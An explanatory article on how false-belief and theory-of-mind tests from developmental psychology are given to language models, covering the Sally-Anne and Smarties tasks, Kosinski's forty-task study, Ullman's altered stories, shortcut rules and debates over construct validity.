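# Do false-belief and theory-of-mind tests measure what language models know about other minds? Scripted stories, transcripts and live conversation

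## The false-belief test and how it is given to a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use them to predict behaviour. The term comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a "theory" because an observer can't see mental states directly and has to infer them.

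The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. A character in a short story comes to believe something untrue, and the experimenter asks a question whose right answer depends on the character's belief, not the facts. Psychologists designed the task for young children. Researchers now also give it to language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and many models pass. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025 on 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task. On the kinds that earlier benchmarks already covered, average accuracy was between 90% and 100% for most questions. Researchers disagree about what such scores mean, and much of the disagreement stems from how the task works.

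### Why the belief has to be false

A correct prediction of someone's behaviour is weak evidence of theory of mind. Suppose a chimpanzee knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another chimpanzee looking for food. It may expect the other to try the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without any idea of what the other knows. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) uses a similar example to explain a point that the philosopher Daniel Dennett made in 1978, in a commentary on Premack and Woodruff. When the other animal's belief is true, an observer can predict where it will search from either the food's location or the animal's belief. When the belief is false, the two predictions differ, because the belief leads the animal to search where it thinks the food is. The philosophers Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman also called for evidence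 about false beliefs that year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition*.

Dennett got the idea for the false-belief test from a puppet show. The hosts of *An Intellectualist Fossil*, a NeuroDiving podcast episode with Dennett as guest, trace it to an Italian performance he watched in 1964. His published example was Punch and Judy. Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside. The children in the audience know she isn't, and they squeal with delight at what is coming. Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) stress that the squeals were the evidence Dennett cared about. He wanted a natural reaction, ideally without words, and did not imagine an adult questioning the children. The psychologists who took up his idea did question them, and most tests of language models follow the psychologists' method.

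### Maxi, Sally and the Smarties tube

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first of these experiments in 1983. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells the story they used. Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard. After Maxi goes to the playground, his mother takes the chocolate out, eats some, puts the rest in a green cupboard and leaves. The test question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

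To pass, children had to point to the original place in two such sketches. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of 6- to 9-year-olds, according to the abstract reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry. Forgetting explains little of the failure, since the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the first location in only about 20% of cases. Wimmer and Perner then extended the story so that the character wants to mislead a rival about where the object is, or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had answered the first question correctly also got this one right 85% of the time. They understood that Maxi, trying to lie, would send his rival to the green cupboard, where the chocolate really was.

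The best-known version uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally comes back. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, asked children where Sally would look for the marble, along with two control questions: where it really was, and where it had been at the beginning. A child who answers both control questions correctly but says Sally will look in the box has followed the story and misjudged only her belief. In a second trial, the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, which gave the children three places to point to.

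Every child answered the control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, whose average mental age was higher than the other groups', 16 failed both trials, each time pointing to where the marble really was. Baron-Cohen and his co-authors concluded that autistic children as a group fail to use a theory of mind. The study made the task famous well beyond developmental psychology.

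In the unexpected-contents task, the false belief comes from a misleading container, not from a moved object, so the test-taker doesn't have to keep track of who was in the room. The experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says sweets, but the tube turns out to hold something else, such as a pencil. The experimenter then asks what the child had thought was inside. Barreau and Morton (1999) report in *Pulling smarties out of a bag* that most 3-year-olds cannot recall their own earlier belief. In another form of the task, the experimenter asks what a friend who has not seen inside will say.

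### The John story, its control and its second-order form

Stories like these need only slight changes to become test items for a language model. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote twelve new stories so that none could have appeared in a model's training text. In a shortened version of one, with the main character renamed John, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. John comes back and wants to read. The correct ending for "John thinks the book is in the" is "box".

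A true-belief control is the same story, except that John watches Anna move the book before he goes out and comes back, so the right answer is "basket". In Trott and colleagues' story, John leaves the room in both versions, so his leaving does not by itself reveal the answer. They also varied which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, and named each place equally often. A model that always picks the place mentioned last would therefore score no better than chance. Together with two kinds of final sentence, these variations produced 16 versions of each story and 192 passages in all.

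Psychologists introduced the true-belief control to check that children who fail the false-belief task can follow the story and the question. Three-year-olds usually can. But Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, describe a U-shaped curve in true-belief performance. Many children begin to fail the true-belief version at about four, when they begin to pass false-belief tasks, and they pass both only at eight to ten.

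One explanation, which would damage the test, is that these children may follow a simple rule that a person who has seen everything will succeed and a person who has missed something will go wrong. A character who steps out, even after watching the move, has arguably missed something. The rule gives the right answer to the false-belief question when there are two hiding places, because there is only one wrong place to look, but it can't pick between two wrong places when there are three. *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (Medical Xpress, 2021) describes work that used a third box for this reason and found reliable understanding at six or seven instead of four. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür favour another explanation, that the true-belief question is so obvious that older children suspect a trick. In a version without any test question, children had to find a sticker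 with the help of a well-informed or misinformed adult, and every age group from four to seven beat chance on the true-belief trials. That counts against a fixed rule, though the same children found the false-belief trials very hard, and only the seven-year-olds beat chance on them.

The control has proved important for language models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran the 192 passages on 17 models and found that larger models did better on the false-belief versions and worse on the true-belief ones. Someone who looked only at the false-belief scores would see steady improvement with size.

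Belief order is the number of beliefs nested in a question. "Where does John think the book is?" is first order. In a second-order version, John sees the move through a window without Anna noticing, and the question is "Where does Anna think that John will look?" The correct answer is the box, although both John and Anna know that the book is in the basket. The only false belief in the story is Anna's belief about what John believes. *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*, the study that gave this form its usual name, covered children from five to ten, who are older than those usually given first-order tasks. Models also do worse on second-order items, with average accuracy about 15% lower than on first-order ones, according to Tong and colleagues.

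### Two ways to put the story to a model

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. An experimenter can therefore stop the story at "John goes to get the book from the" and read off how probable the model makes each of the two places. Trott and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-3, a model from the company OpenAI, and combined the two figures into one score:

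log p(box) − log p(basket)

A score above zero means that the model gives "box" a higher probability than "basket". For example, if "box" has a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10, the score is the natural logarithm of 0.30/0.10, or about 1.1.

Researchers use this score in two ways, and the results can differ. They can count how often the likelier of the two words is the correct one. GPT-3 reached 74.5% on this count. Adults who completed the same sentences reached 82.7% after Trott and colleagues excluded the many online participants who failed an attention check. With those participants included, and counting only answers that named one of the two places, the human figure was 73.1%, slightly below the model's. Researchers can also test whether the score falls when John has watched the move, as GPT-3's did. A model could favour "box" so strongly that it gets every true-belief item wrong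 and still be sensitive to what John knows, because it favours "box" less when he has watched the move.

Comparing the probabilities of the two places yields an answer even if the model assigns a higher probability to another word, such as "shelf". Trott and colleagues therefore also had GPT-3 supply its single most probable next word, and the overall results were the same.

The alternative is to ask the model a question and grade its reply, as one would with a person. A person or an automated system has to grade free-form answers, so many researchers use multiple-choice questions instead. *CogToM* gives the model a scene, a question and four options, and the model answers with a letter. Models sometimes favour a particular letter regardless of which answer it stands for, so Tong and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in different orders and averaged the results.

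Which method suits a model depends on its training:

- A base model has had only the first stage, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text.
- An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and good replies, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text.
- A reasoning model has also learned to work through a problem in writing before it gives its final answer.

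An unfinished sentence suits a base model, which may respond to a question by writing more questions. It suits a reasoning model less well. If the experimenter reads the probabilities straight after the story, the model has no chance to write out its working, and it could well answer an ordinary question differently. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared all three kinds of model by probability. This tests them all in the same way, but it shows how the reasoning models perform without their usual working.

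### Vignette, transcript and live dialogue

In all of these tests, the model reads the story from outside. A vignette is a short scripted story that ends with a question for this outside reader. The narrator gives the model much of the information it needs to answer, stating outright that John left and that Anna moved the book while he was away.

In a transcript task, the model reads a written conversation with no narrator and then answers questions about what the speakers know. Suppose John, Anna and Ben are in a group call. John mentions that his book is in the box, and hangs up. Anna tells Ben that she has since moved it to the basket. John rejoins, and they talk about dinner. The model must say where John thinks the book is and which of the three know where it really is, so it has to work out who was on the call when Anna mentioned moving the book. It is still reading the conversation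 as an outsider, and it can tell from the question that it needs to consider what someone knows.

In live dialogue the model is one of the speakers, and its own turns affect what follows. For example, the model might play Anna, while a person or another model plays John. John comes back and says he is going to read for a while. A considerate partner would mention the basket, but to do that the model has to notice, without being asked what John believes, that he is about to look in the wrong place. Once the model has told him, his belief is no longer false, and telling him again would be a small mistake. If it only wishes him a pleasant evening, John goes to the box. Since no single word is the correct answer, the experimenter has to judge what the model does over several turns.

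Children may encounter these settings in the opposite order from language models. Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022), in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, argue that children first understand beliefs through interaction, when as infants and toddlers they respond directly to someone acting on a mistake, and later come to make detached judgements about what a person believes. Researchers first tested language models on detached judgements.

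### The case against the task, even for children

Well before anyone gave the false-belief task to a language model, Bloom and German offered two reasons why psychologists should stop using it as a test of theory of mind.

Passing the test takes more than theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both places, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Even a child who knows that beliefs can be false has to set aside a good rule of thumb, that people act so as to get what they want. Simplified versions let some younger children pass, but they lower the age of passing by only six months to a year.

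The stronger evidence comes from tasks that have the same structure but don't involve beliefs. In the false-photograph task, someone takes a picture of a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. Three-year-olds fail this too. They also fail when they have to say where a marble is behind a screen while a replica in front of the screen shows the marble somewhere else. So 3-year-olds may fail the Sally task for reasons that have nothing to do with minds. Older autistic children pass the photograph and screen tasks but fail the belief task, so Bloom and German accept that these children's difficulty is with false beliefs.

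Their other reason is that there is more to theory of mind than passing the false-belief task. They cite an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which 2-year-olds watched an attractive toy being put on a high shelf, sometimes with a parent watching and sometimes not. When the children later asked for help, they named the toy and gestured towards its place more often if the parent had been absent. These children were about two years too young to pass the Sally-Anne task, but they adjusted what they communicated to what their listener knew, roughly as a model must in live dialogue. Phillips and Norby, in *Factive Theory of Mind*, make a related objection to the task's logic. The task was meant to show that someone can represent another's view of the world when it differs from their own, but a false belief is only one way for the two to differ. If Anna knows where the key is and John does not, John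 can recognise that she knows something he doesn't, even though neither of them is mistaken.

The philosopher Pierre Jacob is often cited on the other side, though he defends something narrower than the standard task. *What Do False-Belief Tests Show?* (Jacob, 2020) replies to the philosopher Tyler Burge, who had proposed that young children attribute to people only the kind of sensory registration that biologists attribute to snails and ticks. Jacob objects that young children respond differently to someone who is ignorant of a fact and someone who is wrong about it. A child who could think only about what others have registered would struggle to draw that distinction. Jacob also accepts Bloom and German's first reason for doubting the verbal task, which is that passing it also requires understanding the experimenter's question. Failure therefore does not show that a child cannot attribute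 false beliefs.

His case for early belief attribution therefore relies on tests without questions. In Cognition and Culture's *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?* he points to 2-year-olds who looked in advance towards the empty place where a mistaken person was about to search, and to 15-month-olds who looked longer when a person reached somewhere that didn't match her belief. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that some researchers hold that only a test in language can show a real understanding of false beliefs.

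Bloom and German did not want to abolish the task. They wrote that failure may reveal little about a child's or an animal's concepts, but success is informative, and a 2-year-old or a chimpanzee who passed would be big news. That is a safe claim about subjects who have never read a Sally-Anne story, but a language model may have read them in training.

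## What a pass does and does not show

A language model that passes a false-belief test has produced the right words. The claim that it infers what others believe needs four premises, and each has its critics:

1. The model answers the test correctly. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, denied this of the models of the time, because small changes to the stories turned their right answers into wrong ones.
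2. It did not get those answers by luck, from memory or by a shortcut. Researchers attack this premise when they suspect that the model met the items in training, or that the items contain clues to the answer.
3. If luck, memory and shortcuts are out, the model must have worked out what the character believes. Critics reply that a machine might reach a person's answers by some other process. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, for instance, found a similar pattern of internal activity when a model dealt with false beliefs and with out-of-date photographs.
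4. Working out beliefs in short stories is enough for theory of mind. Riemer et al. (2025), in *Position*, object that a model may predict a partner well and still fail to adapt to that partner.

Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is named after. A test can give the same score every time and still lack construct validity.

### Kosinski's forty tasks

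Michal Kosinski of Stanford University made the best-known case that models pass. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024), he tested 11 models on 40 tasks. Half were unexpected-contents tasks, like the Smarties tube, and half were unexpected-transfer tasks, like the stories about Maxi and Sally. Like Trott and colleagues, Kosinski avoided the classic stories, and a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones.

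In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. The model then completes two sentences, with its memory cleared between them. The first, "The cat jumps out of the", checks whether the model has followed the events, and the correct word is "box". The second, "John will look for the cat in the", tests for John's false belief, and the correct word is "basket".

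In the three true-belief controls, John is right about where the cat is. In one, he watches Mark move it. In another, Mark phones to tell him where the cat is now, and John believes him. In the last, Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it and puts it back. Kosinski then swapped the basket and the box in the false-belief story and these three controls, to catch a model that simply prefers one of the words. To solve the task, a model had to correctly complete all 16 sentences across the resulting eight stories.

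The smaller and older models solved none of the 40 tasks. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 5%. The November 2022 version, often called GPT-3.5, solved 20%, as did the March 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75% overall, including 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks.

The controls made a large difference. Kosinski's first version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), had none, and GPT-3.5 solved 37 of the 40 tasks, matching nine-year-olds. Changes to the stories that reviewers requested lowered its score to 60%, and adding the true-belief controls lowered it to 20%, below the average for three-year-olds. ChatGPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% on the original stories to 75% with all the changes.

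Kosinski's claim that ChatGPT-4 matches six-year-olds rests on a loose comparison. The children's figure comes from a meta-analysis of 178 studies that typically scored children more leniently than Kosinski scored the models. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür found that many six-year-olds fail true-belief questions, so children of that age might do considerably worse under Kosinski's scoring rule.

### How far luck could take a model

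Suppose a model picks between the two possible words at random. Its chance of completing all 16 sentences correctly is

(1/2)^16 = 1/65,536

and it would almost certainly solve none of the 40 tasks.

A model that could track events but not beliefs would do better. It would get the eight sentences about the object's real location right and guess only the eight about what the character will do, so its chance of solving a task would be (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. If it also applied the rule that people usually know where things are, it would get the six true-belief predictions right and guess only on the two false-belief stories, which would raise its chance to 1 in 4. Such a model would solve about ten of the 40 tasks, more than GPT-3.5 did.

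A score of 20% is therefore weak evidence on its own, despite the strict scoring. ChatGPT-4's score of 30 out of 40 is much harder to attribute to luck. Even with a 1-in-4 chance on each task, a guesser would score at least that high less than once in ten billion attempts, if its guesses were independent.

### Rules that ignore belief

A model could also follow a simple fixed rule, such as naming the first place the cat was in, naming the last place it was in, or assuming that the character is always wrong. The table shows the answer each rule gives for the sentence about where John will look.

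| Story | Right answer | First place | Last place | Character is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief: John is away when Mark moves the cat | basket | basket (right) | box (wrong) | basket (right) |
| True belief: John watches Mark move the cat | box | basket (wrong) | box (right) | basket (wrong) |
| True belief: Mark puts the cat back in the basket | basket | basket (right) | basket (right) | box (wrong) |
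| False belief with the two places swapped | box | box (right) | basket (wrong) | box (right) |

No rule gets both of the first two stories right, so researchers need both. The other two rows are less useful against these rules. Swapping the places catches a model that always says "basket", but a model that follows the first-place rule or the character-is-wrong rule still answers correctly. The story in which Mark puts the cat back catches only a model that follows the character-is-wrong rule.

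Kosinski's first version included the swapped stories but no true-belief ones. A model could have solved all 20 transfer tasks, as GPT-3.5 did, by following the events and using the first-place rule for every question about John's belief. Kosinski had some evidence against that explanation. In a longer version of the cat story, Mark first moves the cat while John is in the room. GPT-3.5's probability that John would look in the basket dropped to 10% after that move, rose when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved the cat again in John's absence. The first-place rule can't produce that pattern. But this was a single story, and the same model did badly on the true-belief controls over the full set.

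Kosinski also tested whether GPT-3.5 could answer from the vocabulary alone. He shuffled the words of two stories 10,000 times each and gave the model the same three sentences to complete after each shuffled version. It got all three right 3% of the time for one story and 11% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The model therefore needed the order of events as well as the vocabulary.

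A slightly longer rule gives the right answer in all eight versions of the cat story. If the character was away during the move and nobody told him about it, the answer is the place where he left the object; otherwise, it is the place where the object is now. It's debatable whether this rule still counts as a shortcut, since it tracks what John has had a chance to find out, which is a large part of working out what he believes. It would give the wrong answer only in a story where John learns the truth in a way the rule leaves out, such as seeing the cat through the side of a glass box.

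### Patterns that only a machine would notice

A test item can also contain a clue that no person would spot. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) give the example of a multiple-choice test in which the correct options share more words with the question than the wrong ones do. A model could score well by picking the option with the most overlap. In their other example, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom. Even if the wording has no flaw, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

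Human reviewers are unlikely to notice such clues because they can solve the items without them. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, surveyed 16 recent studies that set out to measure theory of mind in language models. Almost all had checked their items for problems a person could identify. Fewer than half had checked for patterns only a machine might exploit, and none of the studies that did found that models outperformed people. Soubki and Rambow conclude that the tests on which models score highly are easier than the others, probably because of such patterns.

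The survey can't show how much of any particular score comes from clues, because it compares different tests, which may vary in difficulty for other reasons. A strict check can also make a test harder, since discarding every item that a simple program can answer removes some fair but easy items too. Still, a reader who sees a near-perfect score should first ask whether anyone ran such a check. Kosinski's swapped stories and true-belief controls partly serve as one, because they change the right answer while leaving most of the words the same.

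### Scores in 2026

By 2026, a pass on the classic tasks was routine. In January of that year, Tong and colleagues reported average scores of 90% to 100% on most questions of the established kinds. Those averages include weak models from 2023, such as the Llama 2 family, which got only about half of the whole benchmark right, so the best models presumably do better than the average on the established tasks. GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored above 80% across all 46 kinds of task, including the new ones, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.1's score may be somewhat inflated, because Tong and colleagues used that model to write most of the questions and reviewed any item on which it disagreed with the human annotators.

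Models released after GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025, had little room to improve on the established tasks. In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues assumed that models solve the classic tasks and asked how they do it.

Success on these tasks may not reflect a general ability. On the same benchmark's questions about what another person can see or otherwise perceive from where they are, the typical model got only about 20% right, slightly below chance. It would be strange for a person to judge others' beliefs well but have almost no idea what they see, since people form many of their beliefs by looking.

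### Accept the tests or doubt them

In the first version of his study, Kosinski argued that a pass would be awkward even for sceptics. If models solve these tasks without theory of mind, then language must contain regularities that give away the answers and that the psychologists who designed the tasks never noticed. Children might be using them too, so decades of research would need to be re-examined. As Ullman restated it, we can either accept the tests and grant that a model that passes them has theory of mind, or deny that it does and re-examine the tests, perhaps even drop them. Ullman took Kosinski to favour the first option. In the later version, Kosinski is more cautious and leaves readers to decide whether today's models have theory of mind.

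One argument for crediting the models with theory of mind is that it is fair to judge them as we judge people, by what they say and do. Kosinski cites Dennett and the mathematician Alan Turing for the view that behaviour is the only evidence available for machines as well. He adds that ChatGPT-4 sometimes went beyond what the task required. After completing the sentence about where the cat jumps out, it wrote that John was surprised because he had expected to find the cat in the basket.

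Kosinski also rejects the idea that learning from text disqualifies a model. Children seem to develop theory of mind partly through stories and family conversations about people who see things differently. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) similarly argue in *Understanding Large Language Models* that critics misunderstand what training on next-word prediction can produce if they take it to mean that a model only memorises patterns.

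Another of Kosinski's arguments is weaker because it rests on a correlation that general skill with language would also produce. Across the 11 models, scores on the contents and transfer tasks correlate at 0.98. Several models scored zero on both kinds of task, and the newest model did best on both. Kosinski takes the correlation as a sign that one ability, perhaps detecting false beliefs, lies behind both.

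Some philosophers would deny that any behaviour could be enough to show understanding. John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese and answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. The replies look fluent, but the person doesn't understand the conversation, and Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand language either. Kosinski replies that the person is comparable to a single neuron. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator does exactly what the neuron did. None of the operators would understand Chinese, but Kosinski thinks the brain as a whole still would, and would still have theory of mind. If he is right, the fact that a model's parts only follow rules is no reason to deny that the model understands. But the argument is only limited support for the claim that language models have theory of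 mind, because a language model, unlike the imagined brain, is not an exact copy of a human one.

Ullman rejects the choice itself. He first replied that the models of 2023 did not really pass, since they failed on altered stories, and he argued that a few such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 but can't do 213 × 261, we suspect that it has memorised the small products, not that it is 99% of the way to multiplication. Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail a story about a transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency.

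Ullman expected later models to pass both the classic tests and his variations, so he added an argument that doesn't depend on models failing. People judge other minds by more than their answers. We can ignore a recorded voice that wishes us a nice day when we walk past a sensor, but ignoring a person who said the same thing would be rude. Children receive far less language than models do, and we have reason to think children are built differently from models. A test may therefore be a good way to study children even if we remain sceptical of a machine that passes it.

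In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position by drawing on animal research, where scientists try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned association, before they credit a chimpanzee with theory of mind. Models learn from text written by people who have a theory of mind, so a model might pass by picking up patterns in that text. Pang and colleagues therefore want tasks with radically different patterns, not just new characters and objects. They also think developers probably trained or engineered newer models to solve these tasks. Their only evidence for this is the sudden jump in scores, which general improvements in the models could also explain.

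A test can be valid for people and invalid for a machine. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal in front of a mirror. A child who touches their own forehead has recognised the reflection as their own. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would have no reason to credit it with self-recognition or to stop using the test with children.

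Kosinski's own defence relies on the same principle. To show that failures can mislead, he mentions an intelligence-test item that poor children got wrong because they had never heard of a regatta. If a difference in background can make a failure misleading, it can make a pass misleading too, and a language model has read more stories about misplaced objects than any child has.

That is enough to escape the dilemma, but it doesn't show that models lack theory of mind. We know that the robot is cheating because we know its program. Nobody wrote down the steps by which a language model arrives at "basket", and they might or might not involve anything like John's belief. A sceptic could also use the argument to reject any result. Ullman accepts that a machine could in principle have theory of mind, but he worries that developers will train models on any variations researchers publish, so that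 a later pass on them would prove little. A sceptic who takes this view has to look for evidence beyond test scores.

### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Call someone's observed action A, and the mental state that a person infers from it M. Some mental process f takes the person from one to the other, so that f(A) = M. A model given the same action arrives at M′ by a process f′. Researchers can then ask two questions:

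- Does M = M′? That is, does the model give the same answers as people?
- Does f = f′? That is, does it get there by the same computation?

A yes to the second question implies a yes to the first, but not the other way round. For example, a table of stored products gives the same answers as a method for multiplying on every problem in the table. A stronger claim than either is that the shared computation is literally a theory, meaning a general model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, which a person runs backwards to infer the belief behind an action.

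On this reading, the two sides are often answering different questions. Most of the favourable studies, such as Kosinski's, compare a model's answers with people's, while most of the unfavourable ones use altered stories to test whether the model uses a similar method. A model could match people on ordinary stories and still use a different method, in which case both sides would be right. Hu and colleagues think researchers should focus on the computation behind the answers, partly because no test could cover all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

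That is a demanding standard, because psychologists don't agree on what computation people use. Besides the literal theory, Hu and colleagues mention two rival accounts, that people imagine what they would do in the other person's place and that they read mental states fairly directly from visible features of behaviour. Until psychologists settle this, nobody can fully check whether a model does what people do. The standard may also be stricter than the question requires, since an animal could work out what others believe by a method unlike ours.

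The claim that language models infer mental states calls for a more modest requirement. The model should use the story to form a representation of what the character believes, by whatever method, and its answer should depend on that representation. Identical answers can't establish this, as Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. They had language models and people play repeated games against an opponent, then checked which of several mathematical models of reasoning best predicted each player's sequence of choices.

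Another approach is to test whether an ability carries over to situations that look different but depend on the same principle. Hu and colleagues recommend AGENT, a set of tests in which a program might learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test scenes then show a barrier with a hole in it. The program will predict that the character goes through the hole if it has learned that people avoid needless effort, but not if it has learned only about bridges. Researchers testing a finished language model have usually had no control over its training data, so they have to change the story instead.

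## Altered stories that change the right answer

To test what a model's answer depends on, a researcher can take a false-belief story and add one detail that lets the character learn the truth. The characters, the objects and the order of events stay the same, but the right answer changes. The model should change its answer too if it relies on what the character knows, but it will probably keep the old one if it relies on the story's resemblance to many others about misplaced objects.

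True-belief controls do this in a few standard ways, and a model could learn a rule for those. Ullman looked for less familiar ones.

### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman gave two of Kosinski's stories to GPT-3.5, the model that had done best on them, and all four of its answers were correct. In the first story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of", and 82% after "She loves eating", which ends a sentence about how delighted Sam is with her find. In the other story, about John, Mark and the cat, it gave "basket" a probability of 98% both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look.

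Ullman altered each story in four ways. The table shows how probable GPT-3.5 still made the old answer, which the alteration had made wrong.

| Change to the story | Old answer | What the character believes | What the character loves eating, or where he will look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
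| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are a glass chest and a transparent box | chest | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

The old answer was still more likely in 15 of the 16 cases. GPT-3.5 also gave the wrong answer when the containers were ordinary but the cat's tail stuck out of the box and John looked carefully around the room.

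The question about Mark is the most informative because answering it requires no reasoning about glass, labels or phone calls. Mark put the cat in the box himself, yet GPT-3.5 answered as if anyone who returns to the room in such a story must be mistaken.

Some of the other items have flaws. All four cat stories keep the original's sentence saying that the returning character doesn't know what happened while he was away. In the phone-call story, that sentence fits poorly with the news that Mark has told John his plan. If Sam can neither read nor see into the bag, she has no reason to expect either chocolate or popcorn, but the test compares only those two words. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to details unrelated to the story. Ullman first reported that it got both sentences about the transparent bag wrong, but he later found that a stray double space in his text had made "chocolate" the likelier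 word in the second.

### From examples to a test set

Eight examples on one model can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how common it is. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) therefore built a larger set in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, a paper named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. They took Kosinski's 40 stories, wrote up to four of Ullman's alterations for each, and added true-belief versions of the contents stories, which made 183 test items.

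On the unaltered stories about moved objects, GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the other person. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent, and also when the object was on them instead of in them. In the stories about a container's contents, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored 18.8% when the container was transparent.

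Guessing between two places would give about 50%, so a score of zero suggests that GPT-4 kept choosing the old answer. It may not have done so every time, because Shapira and colleagues noticed that the newer models sometimes replied "both" or "none of the above". The categories are small, since the 73 items about moved objects are split among the standard story and four alterations.

The older text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, did better on three of the altered versions. It scored 93.8% on questions about the other person, 71.4% when the object was on the containers and 66.7% when they were transparent. As in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' later comparison of larger and smaller models, the model that did better on the standard story was also more likely to give that story's answer where it was wrong. In one example, ChatGPT read that Natalie puts a ring in box A and that Michal moves it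 to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen Michal move the ring.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two causes. People seldom write down the obvious, so training text contains few stories in which someone looks for an object and finds it where they expected. Developers also train newer models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail as important, including a label that the character can't read.

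The study's wider survey covered 15 models and six kinds of task, with uneven results. One model correctly answered 96% of questions about the behaviour of two triangles and a circle in a cartoon. On stories about tactless remarks, the best model answered every question correctly for only 27% of the stories, below the 30% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general.

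### Do the altered stories test beliefs or knowledge of glass?

A model might know that people believe what they see, but not realise that a person can see through a transparent bag. Its error would then be about physics, not minds. Kosinski raised this possibility, and Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested it in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*.

Pi and colleagues used 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels. In one, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They then spelled out, one at a time, the inferences that a reader normally makes without help, and collected 20 answers to each version of each story.

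| Wording | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference. Accuracy rose sharply only when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents. A control version, in which she recognised the label, was just as long and differed by only a word or two, but it helped very little. GPT-3.5 reached 54% with the most helpful wording, barely better than guessing.

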